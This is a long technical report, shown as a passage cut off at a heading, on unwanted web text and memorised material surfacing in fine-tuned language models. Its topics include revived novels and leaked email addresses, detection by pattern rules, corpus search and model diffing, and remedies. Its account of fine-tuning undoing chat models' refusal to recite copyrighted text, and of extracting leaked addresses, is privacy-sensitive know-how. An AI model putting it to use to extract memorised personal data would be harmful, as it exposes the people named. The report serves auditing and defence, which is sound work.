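| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 82% |

The researchers also tried to predict the five choices from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, they did no better than chance with the model trained on all five labels. Half of that model's training documents had no labels, but it had apparently still come to rely on them. Fine-tuning a model with metadata and then leaving the metadata out of the prompt may therefore make the start of a text even less stable. The experiment used artificial sequences, and a real sentence may reveal its register sooner.

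The hospital's model is fairly unlikely to mix registers at the start of a note, because the doctor's request already contains clinical language. The risk is higher at the end. In the middle of a sentence, grammar and subject restrict what can come next. After a finished follow-up plan and a line break, many continuations are possible, and on web pages they often include contact details, links or a copyright notice. The fine-tuning notes contain nothing after that point to correct these predictions, but they can teach the model to stop there.

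### When the model does not learn to stop

Fine-tuning can fail to teach a model to stop even when the training files contain end-of-text tokens. The usual cause is the padding fault described earlier, in which the end-of-text token is also used for padding and so is left out of the loss. The *TRL documentation* from Hugging Face, a company that publishes widely used software for training language models, warns users to choose a padding token different from the end-of-text token.

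A thread on the company's forum, *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, describes a typical case. A user fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on texts, some of which were followed by end tokens. The loss fell steadily, but the model always wrote until it reached the length limit. A participant later traced this to the padding fault. The loss can fall despite this fault because its calculation excludes the positions where the model should stop.

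If the training program excludes the last position of each note from the loss, the fine-tuned model may stop less often than the base model. Training lowers the score of the end-of-text token at every position where a note continues, and normally raises it at the last position. Excluding that position leaves only the reductions.

In the invented table of next tokens for the hospital's model, the end-of-text token had a probability of 70% and "Contact" had 4%. If the model could never end a note there, the other probabilities would grow in proportion, and "Contact" would rise from 4% to 13%, or from one note in 25 to about one in eight. Notes that didn't get a signature at that point would continue, and one could still start at any later line break.

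What the model writes instead of stopping depends on the layout of the fine-tuning examples:

| Layout of the notes in fine-tuning | What the model learns to do after a finished note | Probable output after the note |
|---|---|---|
| Separate notes, with the end token included in the loss | Stop | Usually nothing |
| Separate notes, with the end token missing or excluded from the loss | Nothing | More clinical text, or whatever the base model favours, including web text |
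| Notes joined into one stream without end tokens | Begin another note | A second note, perhaps about a different patient |

The second layout is the most likely to produce artefacts, because it leaves the base model's predictions after a finished note largely uncorrected. This is an inference from how training works, as the forum users describe models that would not stop but not what the extra text contained. The third layout resembles Branwen's plainest format, and its typical fault is rambling within the fine-tuned register. If the hospital's model adds a second patient's note instead of a signature, the likely cause is the way the notes were joined rather than a pattern left over from the web.

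## When fine-tuning brings back earlier training text

Fine-tuning usually makes pre-training text rarer in a model's output, as it did in Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 models and Salerno and colleagues' code models. But it can also make old text easier to produce, even when the new material does not contain it. This could happen in at least three ways:

- The new task may resemble recitation. If the fine-tuning examples are passages that the model has already memorised, recalling them is an easy way to lower the loss, and the model may then recall other memorised text too.
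- Fine-tuning may weaken a habit of not reciting. Developers train chat models to answer in fresh words and to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and further training on something else can wear this habit down.
- The new data may strengthen traces of similar old data. Text about one person called McCarthy, for example, might make another McCarthy's email address easier to recall.

### Novels in the output of chat models

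In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) to expand plot summaries into passages from published books. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books and compared the output with the originals. For 30 of these books, the models had been fine-tuned on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, they had been fine-tuned only on books by Haruki Murakami.

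Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries in its own words and never matched more than 26 consecutive words. After training on Murakami, it produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* in a single output, and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 452 words of *A Game of Thrones*. Both passages are more than ten times the 50-token threshold for memorisation.

The paper's main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a match of at least five consecutive words. Liu and colleagues generated 100 outputs for each summary and pooled the matches, excluding wording already in the summary. Average coverage was 48.5% for the books tested after training on Murakami and 35.2% for the others, compared with 7.4% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. The abstract gives a maximum of 85–90%, but the highest value in the detailed results is 91.9%, for GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

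The two averages come from different groups of books. The group with the higher average includes many best-sellers, which tended to have higher coverage, so the gap does not mean that Murakami's books work better than an author's own. When the researchers replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors, the results barely changed.

### What the coverage figure counts

The coverage figure drew detailed criticism in September 2026. One objection is that five words are too few, because unrelated texts often share phrases of that length. Pooling 100 outputs adds to the problem. Suppose that each output has a 2% chance of matching any given word of a passage as part of some short phrase. If the outputs are independent, the chance that at least one of them matches the word is

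$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

Coverage would then be 87%, although a typical output matched only 2% of the passage. High coverage does not mean that a model wrote out most of a book, because the matches are scattered across many outputs. Finding them and putting them in order requires a copy of the book.

A later version of the paper breaks coverage down by the length of the longest match that includes each word:

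| Length of match | Share of coverage, trained on Murakami | Share of coverage, trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Multiplying these shares by the average coverage shows that matches of 50 words or more make up about 2.7% of a typical book in the Murakami condition and 0.6% in the other. Individual books differ widely. For GPT-4o, such matches make up 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. By contrast, Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis* has a coverage of 43.0%, but no output from GPT-4o matched more than 17 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to write. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, but no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its intended passage.

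Another objection is that the summaries may reveal the wording. Suppose a summary reads "Anna, with her brother Tom, leaves the station and returns to the house by the river", and the novel reads "Anna and Tom returned to the house". A model could easily write those seven words without having seen the novel, but they would still count as a match because they share no run of five words with the summary.

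Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that overlapped more with their source passages led to longer matches, and found almost no correlation (between −0.04 and 0.08 across four measures of overlap). This is good evidence that leaked wording does not explain the long matches. It is weaker evidence that leaked wording does not explain coverage, because coverage consists mostly of short matches.

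The critics' remaining objection is that the paper lacks a suitable negative control, a test on text that the models cannot have memorised. Books published after the models' training data ended would work, because any coverage of them would have to come from chance, style or the summaries. In the paper's two other controls, two unrelated books cover each other by 0.9% on average, and the fine-tuned models' output for one book covers an unrelated book by 11.1%. Neither control includes a summary of the scored book, so neither measures how much coverage comes from the summaries.

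The 11.1% is also higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, when it did have summaries of the right books. Fine-tuning on novels probably makes a model's prose share more short phrases with novels in general, whether or not it has memorised them. So some of the rise in coverage must come from style, but without newer books it is impossible to say how much.

These objections don't explain the long passages. A model cannot assemble 400 consecutive words of a novel from a summary half as long as the passage. Also, among matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's came from parts of the book that the summary did not describe. The models had memorised these passages earlier, and fine-tuning made them easier to produce. For most of the books, though, the long passages add up to far less text than the coverage figures suggest.

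### Recitation or a weakened habit

Meta published both the pre-trained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which helps to separate the possible causes. Liu and colleagues measured coverage of the same books at each stage. Coverage reached 92.0% in the pre-trained version, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the chat version, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after they fine-tuned the chat version on Murakami. Short matches inflate these figures too, but the changes are too large for the 11.1% chance level to explain.

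This pattern suggests that chat training suppressed the memorised text without erasing it, and that later fine-tuning partly reversed the suppression. This would also help explain why the results for the novels differ from those for GPT-2 and StarCoder2. Those models had no chat training, so there was no suppression for fine-tuning to reverse, and the researchers saw only forgetting. Both effects may have occurred in Llama, since the fine-tuned version recalled more than the chat version but less than the pre-trained one.

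A weakened habit probably doesn't explain everything. The researchers also fine-tuned the three main models on 5,736 machine-written stories, with the same number of examples and the same kind of task as the Murakami data. They tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The table shows coverage, followed by the longest match in a single output.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After machine-written stories | After Murakami |
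|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3%, 18 words | 19.4%, 18 words | 72.3%, 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported | 28.2%, 64 words | 70.8%, 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Not reported | 20.3%, 90 words | 50.6%, 244 words |

Fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought back much shorter passages than fine-tuning on Murakami's books, and in GPT-4o none longer than before fine-tuning. This suggests that not just any further training is enough to remove the habit. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain and almost certainly in the models' pre-training data, worked about as well as Murakami's. This fits the idea that the models learned to recite, because they could lower the loss on a Woolf novel by recalling it but had no memory of the machine-written stories.

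The stories differ from the novels in style as well as in whether the models had seen them, which weakens the comparison. Training on literary prose may make a model more likely to write like a published novel, and therefore to reproduce one it has already seen. New novels by human writers would be a fairer comparison because they would be literary but unfamiliar to the models.

Shared wording seems a less likely cause. Murakami's books share few distinctive phrases with *The Handmaid's Tale*, and fine-tuning Llama on English text also brought back passages from two French novels. The best evidence that new data can strengthen traces of similar old data comes from much shorter strings.

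### Email addresses that surface later in training

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia articles, using each address once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on these articles and saved a copy of the model after each tenth of the training. They prompted each copy with 25,000 short pieces of web text and searched the output for the addresses. Before fine-tuning, the model had produced none of the addresses from the same prompts.

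Some addresses appeared in the output soon after the model had trained on them. Others appeared only later, after the model had trained on different text. The researchers call this second pattern "assisted memorisation", and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. They found similar patterns in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

To test whether the later text mattered, the researchers went back to the point where the model had seen an address and continued training on different articles from the same collection. They repeated this seven times for each of four addresses, and the address appeared in only 36% of the runs, so more training did not always make such addresses appear.

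The researchers then collected 177 addresses that had surfaced late. They removed the text containing names from those addresses from the latest stage of training and repeated that stage. Only ten of the addresses still appeared. Most of the training text stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that shared names bring addresses back.

Adding addresses had a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models from the same starting point, the first on a tenth of the addresses and the last on all of them. With top-k sampling, the model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57, and the one trained on all of them leaked 283. Some of this increase is expected because there were more addresses to leak. But in 41 of 45 comparisons, a fixed group of addresses also leaked more when the training data contained additional ones. For the first tenth of the addresses, the increase was more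 than sevenfold. A model trained on more addresses probably also writes addresses more often, so part of the effect may come from learning the format better, not from recalling particular addresses better.

Removing leaked addresses from the fine-tuning data can cause a model to leak others. Borkar (2023) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles containing 6,523 addresses and found 44 of them in its output. He deleted those 44 from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model leaked 20 addresses that the first one had not, so deletion reduced the number of leaked addresses by about half.

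This experiment alone cannot show that the deletion exposed the 20 addresses, because two training runs on identical data can also leak different addresses. The later study tested this by training five more models on the unchanged data. Models trained after a deletion leaked more new addresses than the models trained on unchanged data, whether the researchers had deleted the leaked addresses or a random tenth of all addresses. After four rounds of deletion, the same prompts with greedy decoding produced no more addresses, though other prompts or sampling methods might have.

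The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity under the first model, which suggests that it had been close to producing them. A single test can therefore miss strings that a model would produce after a small change in its training data.

### From deliberate recall to accidental artefacts

All the addresses in these experiments came from the fine-tuning data, so they were leaks of that data, not pre-training artefacts. Borkar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can expose addresses from pre-training in the same way, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly. If they are right, the hospital faces little risk of this because it removed the names from its notes. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails full of names would face more risk.

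The hospital's notes are also private, so its model could not have learned to recite them in pre-training. In that respect, they resemble the machine-written stories more than the novels. But a model has often already seen poems from Project Gutenberg or articles from Wikipedia, and fine-tuning on them could reward recall.

A weakened habit is the most relevant cause for a hospital that starts from a chat model. Chat training may have hidden the model's tendency to add signatures without removing it, as it hid the novels in Llama. Signatures that appear after fine-tuning therefore may not come from the hospital's own files, even if the chat model added none before. If the developer has published the pre-trained version, the hospital should also run it on the notes to see whether it adds signatures. The evidence for such hiding so far comes from books, and it is unclear whether chat training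 also suppresses signatures and sign-up notices.

We can learn very little from these experiments about how often old text returns by accident. Liu and colleagues described the passages they were looking for and sampled each one 100 times, and the tests on email addresses used thousands of prompts taken from the web, while a doctor who asks for a note does neither. The closest result to an accident is that summaries also brought back memorised text from parts of a book they did not describe. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same passage. These unplanned passages tended to be similar in meaning to the summary, so a request about chest pain would be more likely to bring back a memorised medical web page than an unrelated person's contact details.

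## How artefacts are detected

Someone who has only a fine-tuned model's output can search it for strings that look like addresses or links, or for a sudden change of style. Other methods also need a corpus to search, the probabilities two models assign to each token, or the models' internal activations. Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, such as protecting privacy or auditing models. No single method can check all three conditions for a pre-training artefact.

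### Pattern rules

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. For an email address, the pattern might be some permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain name. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) combines regular expressions with rules about context in a tool called R&R (regexes and rules), which looks for email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and North American phone numbers. The tool rejects a possible phone number if another digit follows it, if the area code is invalid, or if nearby text suggests a part number or an ISBN.

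The researchers ran R&R on the Pile, an open training corpus of 383 billion tokens. They checked 1,000 of R&R's detections by hand, 250 of each kind, and found that 483 were genuine. They used these checks to estimate how many genuine strings the whole corpus contains. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of memorisation.

| Kind of string | Detections in the Pile | Estimated genuine | Share genuine | Reproduced verbatim by Pythia-6.9b |
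|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% | 19.6% |
| IP address | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% | 14.2% |
| Phone number | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% | 3.3% |
| Phone number with +1 | 0.17 million | 0.03 million | 17% | 4.9% |

Most of the detected phone numbers were false alarms, because many other numbers have ten digits. One example is 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type in programming, which begins with a Dallas area code. The older patterns from *What's In My Big Data?* were less accurate, and almost none of their phone detections in the Pile were genuine.

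Subramani and colleagues measured only precision, the share of detections that are genuine. They did not measure recall, the share of genuine strings that the tool detects, because that would have meant reading whole documents. It is therefore unclear how many addresses R&R misses.

In the memorisation test, Pythia models received up to 80 of the tokens that preceded each of the 483 strings and continued the text with greedy decoding. The model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of the strings verbatim, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The results for phone numbers rest on very few cases, since 3.3% is two numbers out of 61. None of these models had been narrowly fine-tuned, and every prompt came from the page that contained the string. The 13.6% therefore roughly indicates how much a base model can recall, but not how often an address would appear in a clinical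 note.

For the hospital, pattern rules have one clear advantage over the methods that Borkar and Lee and colleagues used: they find invented email addresses as easily as real ones. The hospital can also measure false alarms with little effort. It has removed contact details from its notes, so any match in the notes is either a false alarm or a detail someone missed.

The rules miss copyright lines, job titles, invitations to subscribe and any other artefact without a telltale string. R&R would also miss most phone numbers from outside North America.

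### Changes of register

A register classifier can in principle find a newsletter notice that contains no address or link. In *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation*, Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala (2025) trained one on whole web pages from CORE, the hand-labelled collection, then applied it to parts of pages to find where the register changes.

Their program treats every gap between sentences as a possible boundary. It compares the classifier's register probabilities for the text before and after the gap, first using all the text, then the nearest five sentences on each side, then the nearest two. It splits the page at the gap with the largest average difference if the predicted registers differ and the difference exceeds a threshold. It then repeats the process on each part, up to four levels deep.

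Two specialists rated the boundaries in 75 pages, giving average scores of 4.13 and 4.29 out of 5. The program split 26% of pages across the whole collection. In one typical case, it separated a blogger's story about a "taco dog" from the recipe that followed.

The method would need changes before it could find a signature. To avoid splitting off fragments, the program multiplies the difference between two parts of a text by the length of the shorter part, as a fraction of 8,192 tokens. The threshold for a boundary is 0.05. Taken literally, this means that the shorter part must have at least 410 tokens, even if the two registers differ as much as possible. A four-line signature might have 40. Removing the scaling would make short passages detectable but also produce more false boundaries.

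Counting grammatical features has a similar limit. Nieth and colleagues used Biber's 67 features to compare human and machine-written corpora. The counts become stable only in texts of about 400 tokens or more. A hospital could use these counts to check whether its model's notes resemble real ones overall, but a few stray lines in one note out of 25 would hardly affect the result.

CORE's categories also fit poorly, because none of them covers clinical notes or correspondence. The hospital would probably do better to train its own classifier to tell short passages of its notes apart from short passages of web text. For other languages, it could start from the classifier in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which covers 16 languages and 25 register classes.

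A change of register alone is not evidence of a pre-training artefact, because a model fine-tuned on notes that sometimes end with a letter to the patient should change register at that point.

### Searching the training corpus

Searching a corpus can show whether a suspicious passage existed before the model wrote it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. The system works with OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

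The system relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. For each position in the answer, it looks up the text that begins there. The longest match is always with one of the two neighbouring entries in the list, so one lookup per position is enough.
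2. It discards any match that lies inside a longer one.
3. It keeps the matches made up of the rarest tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation.

A match cannot continue past a full stop or a line break. This makes the results easier to read, but it divides a four-line signature into at least four short matches and can break an email address at each dot.

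Querying the underlying index directly avoids this problem. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for that index, users can search for two strings within 100 tokens of each other. The hospital could check whether the communications officer's name appears near the phone number. For very common strings, the engine examines only a sample of documents, so it can report no matches when some exist.

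As of mid-2026, the index covers the training data of several OLMo 2 models, as well as C4, the Pile and other open corpora. Ai2 also connected Olmo 3, released in November 2025, to OLMoTrace, according to an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Researchers who want to study artefacts in small, recent models could use Olmicro, a suite of five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Wiggers (2026) announced the suite for Ai2 on 30 November in *Introducing Olmicro*.

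Most developers keep their training data secret, so a search has to use a substitute for it. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made such searches more practical with a compressed index 44% the size of the text. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists about 83 terabytes of searchable text, including seven monthly Common Crawl collections from January to July 2025. The index stores raw bytes instead of tokens, so a query can begin or end in the middle of a word, but capitalisation must match.

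A match in a substitute corpus shows that the text was on the web, not that the model trained on it. If the model is older than the crawl, the page may have appeared after training ended. The lack of a match is even weaker evidence about the training data, because the developer may have used other crawls, books or licensed data.

Exact search also fails when a model changes details. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers renamed variables and functions in code, then tried to trace it to its source. OLMoTrace did well on windows of seven tokens, but on windows of more than 15 tokens its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. An invented signature should cause the same problem, because its name and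 number match no page and the only matching text may be a job title, such as "Senior Communications Officer", that appears on thousands of pages.

Approximate search can help when the wording has changed slightly. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that finds the phrases most similar to a query in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. The tool could find a sign-up notice with a few altered words, but not an invented name.

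Liu and colleagues point out that even an exact match does not show that a particular document caused the output. Gradient-based attribution addresses causation more directly by estimating how much each training document influenced a prediction. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The scores for single documents were too noisy to be useful, so Riedl grouped documents into 576 combinations of format and topic. This approach might show that contact pages as a group taught a model to write signatures, but it could not identify which page led to a particular signature.

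### Comparing the base and fine-tuned models

Anyone who can obtain token probabilities from both models can test directly whether the base model favours a passage. For a passage that runs from token $a$ to token $b$ of a text $x$, define the span score as

$$S = \sum_{t=a}^{b}\left[\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is all the text before token $t$. If $S$ is positive, the passage is $e^S$ times as probable under the base model as under the fine-tuned one. Carlini and colleagues used a related comparison between two models to find memorised text in GPT-2.

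A high score suggests an artefact because fine-tuning normally makes text more probable if it resembles the fine-tuning corpus and less probable if it doesn't. The following scores for passages in a hospital note are calculated from invented probabilities.

| Passage | Tokens | Average difference per token | Span score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine sentence about chest pain | 20 | −1.4 | −28 |
| Signature, opening word "Contact" | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
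| Signature, remaining text | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Correct name of a rare drug | 4 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Broken characters | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |

The complete signature has a score of 9.7, so it is about 16,000 times as probable under the base model as under the fine-tuned model. More than a third of the score comes from the word "Contact", which has a probability of 4% under the base model and 0.1% under the fine-tuned model. After that word, a signature is likely under both models, and their predictions for the rest of it are similar.

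A high score therefore doesn't prove that a passage is a pre-training artefact. The rare drug scores almost as high as the signature because the fine-tuning notes never mention it. The broken characters score even higher, although the base model also gives them a very low probability. Checking the base model's probability for the passage would rule out the broken characters, but not the drug.

The score can also miss a real artefact. If fine-tuning has barely changed what the model generates after a finished note, the two models will assign the signature similar probabilities and its score will be close to zero. The artefact would then stand out only because the surrounding clinical text has strongly negative scores. The threshold should therefore be based on the scores of ordinary notes and account for length, because the score is a sum.

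If the hospital started from a chat model, it should also compute the score with the earlier pre-trained version, because chat training may have hidden the signatures. No published study appears to have measured how well the span score detects stray web text in fine-tuned models.

### Finding what fine-tuning added

Two recent methods also compare a fine-tuned model with its base model to reveal what fine-tuning added. Because artefacts are left over from pre-training, these methods are mainly useful here for ruling out the fine-tuning data as the source of a suspicious passage.

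Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), from Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, generates text with the difference between the two models exaggerated. At each step, it scores every possible token $v$ as

$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x_{<t}) - \beta\log p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x_{<t})$$

and converts the scores into probabilities. With $\beta = 0$ there is no contrast. The method also excludes any token whose probability under the fine-tuned model is less than $\alpha$ times that of the most probable token. The default values are $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

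The method would hide web signatures in the hospital's model. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "Follow" a 15% chance and "Contact" 0.1%, while the base model gives them 2% and 4%. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio of the probability of "Follow" to that of "Contact" rises from 150 to 45,000. The method also excludes "Contact" altogether for being too improbable.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested CDD on 20 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on machine-written documents about one set of false facts. They generated 50 texts from each model without its chat template, starting from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The". One language model summarised the texts, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5 by how many specific facts it contained. CDD's average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models.

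The researchers also report that, without contrast, the mean score for Qwen3 32B was only 1.82. They take this as evidence that the base model's general tendencies hide the effects of fine-tuning in large models, but their results for other settings weaken this explanation.

| Qwen3 32B | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast ($\beta = 0$) | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 3.96 | 3.49 |
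| $\beta = 2$ | 4.36 | 4.11 |

Ordinary sampling ($\beta = 0$, $\alpha = 0$) gave a score of 3.13, so much of the low score came from excluding less probable tokens. Contrast still helped at both values of $\alpha$, so the base model's tendencies probably did hide some of what the fine-tuned model had learned.

CDD needs the full next-token probabilities of both models, which many commercial services do not provide. The Activation Difference Lens needs even more access, because it uses the models' internal activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced this method in 2025. The method translates the average difference in activations into the tokens it most resembles, and also adds that difference to the fine-tuned model as it generates text. In most of the models tested, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning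 subject.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with ten times as many questions. The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed web text into the fine-tuning data.

On the 20 models with false facts, the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on Brzozowski and colleagues' scale and scored lower than CDD on 19 of them. It usually revealed the subject but not the details. CDD is therefore more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its files contain stray signatures.

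### The case of Dr. Elena Rodriguez

CDD found that a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in the output, as a cake researcher in some models and as a drug regulator, a technology executive, a political researcher or a chemist in others. She came from the fine-tuning data, but someone could easily mistake her for a pre-training artefact, because an expert with a title and a common name looks like something from a news site and none of the false facts involved her.

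Brzozowski and colleagues searched the fine-tuning documents and found that Anthropic's Claude, which had written them, had reused the same invented expert for unrelated subjects. For four of the five subjects, her name appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and in 14% to 48% of CDD's output. For the fifth, cake, it appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of the output. The frequency of a name in CDD's output therefore does not reliably indicate its frequency in the corpus.

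A web search might have led to the wrong conclusion. Invented experts of this kind are now listed as authors on 1,655 records in Zenodo, a public research repository, so a match in a recent crawl may be text that another model wrote, not the source from which the model under test learned the name. Searching the fine-tuning files first avoids this mistake and takes almost no effort.

### How many flagged texts are false alarms

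When artefacts are rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than true detections. If 0.5% of 10,000 generated notes contain an artefact, a detector that catches 90% of these and flags 1% of the clean notes will produce 45 true detections and about 100 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an artefact | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean notes | About 100 | About 9,850 | 9,950 |

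Only 45 of about 145 flagged notes contain an artefact, a precision of 31%. If artefacts occurred in one note in 25, as in the earlier example, the same detector would find 360 artefacts and raise 96 false alarms, a precision of 79%. A precision measured on one model therefore does not apply to another that produces artefacts at a different rate.

Reading the 145 flagged notes is much less work than reading all 10,000. Alternatively, the hospital could run a second detector on the flagged notes. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would keep about 40 of the true detections and only one false alarm. But real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes. For example, a note that correctly includes a pharmacy's phone number could set off both a pattern rule and a register classifier.

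The share of flagged notes also overstates how common artefacts are. In the example it is 1.45%, nearly three times the true rate. If $q$ is the share of notes flagged, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the estimated true rate is

$$\frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.0145 - 0.01}{0.9 - 0.01} \approx 0.5\%$$

This correction is sensitive to small errors in $f$. If the false-alarm rate were 1.4% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would mean an artefact rate of only about 0.05%. The hospital can estimate $f$ by running the detector on several thousand real notes that were not used in fine-tuning. To estimate $r$, it can insert web signatures and notices into some of those notes and count how many the detector finds. Artefacts that the model writes itself may be harder to detect, however, because they may blend in better.

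## How artefacts are reduced

No published study appears to have measured how many web signatures a narrowly fine-tuned model still adds after a remedy is applied. Two experiments come close, because they measured text from pre-training. In one, Lee and colleagues filtered their fine-tuning corpora, which mainly reduced paraphrases of web text. The other tested ParaPO, a method that trains a model to avoid wording it has memorised. The rest of the evidence comes from related problems, such as leaks of fine-tuning data, forgetting and models that do not stop generating text. A remedy that prevents leaks of fine-tuning data can fail against artefacts, because they are pre-training patterns that the fine-tuning data did not correct.

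### Cleaning the pre-training data

Developers can remove boilerplate and duplicates from a base model's training data, which helps because a model memorises a passage more readily the more often it occurs. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which removing exact duplicates substantially reduced memorisation and improved the models' results on other tasks.

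Deduplication should work well against newsletter notices and copyright lines, which have thousands of identical copies on the web, but much less well against signatures. The usual procedure removes repeated passages of 50 tokens or more, as Joshi and Smith point out, so it leaves an email address on an otherwise unique page. A model can also learn the layout of a signature from a million different ones without seeing any of them twice.

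Boilerplate removal has to cover near-copies as well as exact copies, because Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that models could still complete many passages after the exact copies were removed.

The hospital can choose between base models, though it cannot clean another developer's pre-training data. To compare candidates, it can generate continuations of 1,000 finished notes with each model and count the signatures that appear, which takes little computing time. No one has tested whether a cleaner pre-training corpus leads to fewer artefacts after fine-tuning.

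The few organisations that can afford to pre-train a model can also include their specialised text from the start. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that this improved results in the specialised field, however much general text the researchers mixed in later. They did not measure whether it also reduced stray text.

### Cleaning the fine-tuning corpus

If the fine-tuning files contain email signatures, the model learns to write them. The signatures it then produces would not be pre-training artefacts, but a reader of the output could not tell the difference, so it is worth removing signatures from the files.

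Joshi and Smith measured the effect of removing email headers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 10,000 Enron emails, which contained 24,480 different addresses. The most frequent address appeared 879 times. In one version of the corpus, they deleted headers with repeated addresses and kept the body of each email. They prompted the models with 16,000 pieces of web text and searched the output for addresses from the corpus. Averaged over 30 saved copies of each model, the share of addresses that leaked fell from 0.308% to 0.084%, or from about 75 addresses to 21.

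Perplexity on held-out emails rose by 23.85%, but this figure may overstate how much the model got worse. If the test emails still had their headers, part of the increase arose because the model now gives headers a lower probability, which is not a problem for a hospital that wants no headers in its output.

Automatic tools for removing personal details can miss sentences that identify people indirectly. In *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) planted 50 sensitive sentences of this kind in a training corpus and ran a tool that replaces names, dates, organisations and numbers. The tool protected only two of them. The result is weak evidence about contact blocks, which pattern rules find much more easily, but it does show that a corpus is not necessarily anonymous just because such a tool finds nothing left to remove.

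The way the hospital removes a signature also affects what the model learns to write. If the hospital replaces the details with placeholders, the model learns to write a signature with placeholders, as the models trained on German medical records did. A program can delete the placeholders afterwards, but the model may sometimes invent a name instead. If the hospital deletes the whole block and ends the note there, the model learns to stop at that point. After removing signatures, the hospital should test the model again, because removing some addresses from a corpus can expose others.

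Cleaning matters even more when another model writes the training examples. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a fragment resembling leftover HTML, made of markup, invented identifiers and numbers, throughout a set of documents. They then had six models, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion weights, write questions about the documents. All six wrote questions about the fragment. A hospital that generates questions from its web pages could therefore end up training its model on menus and page footers.

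### Opening markers and metadata tags

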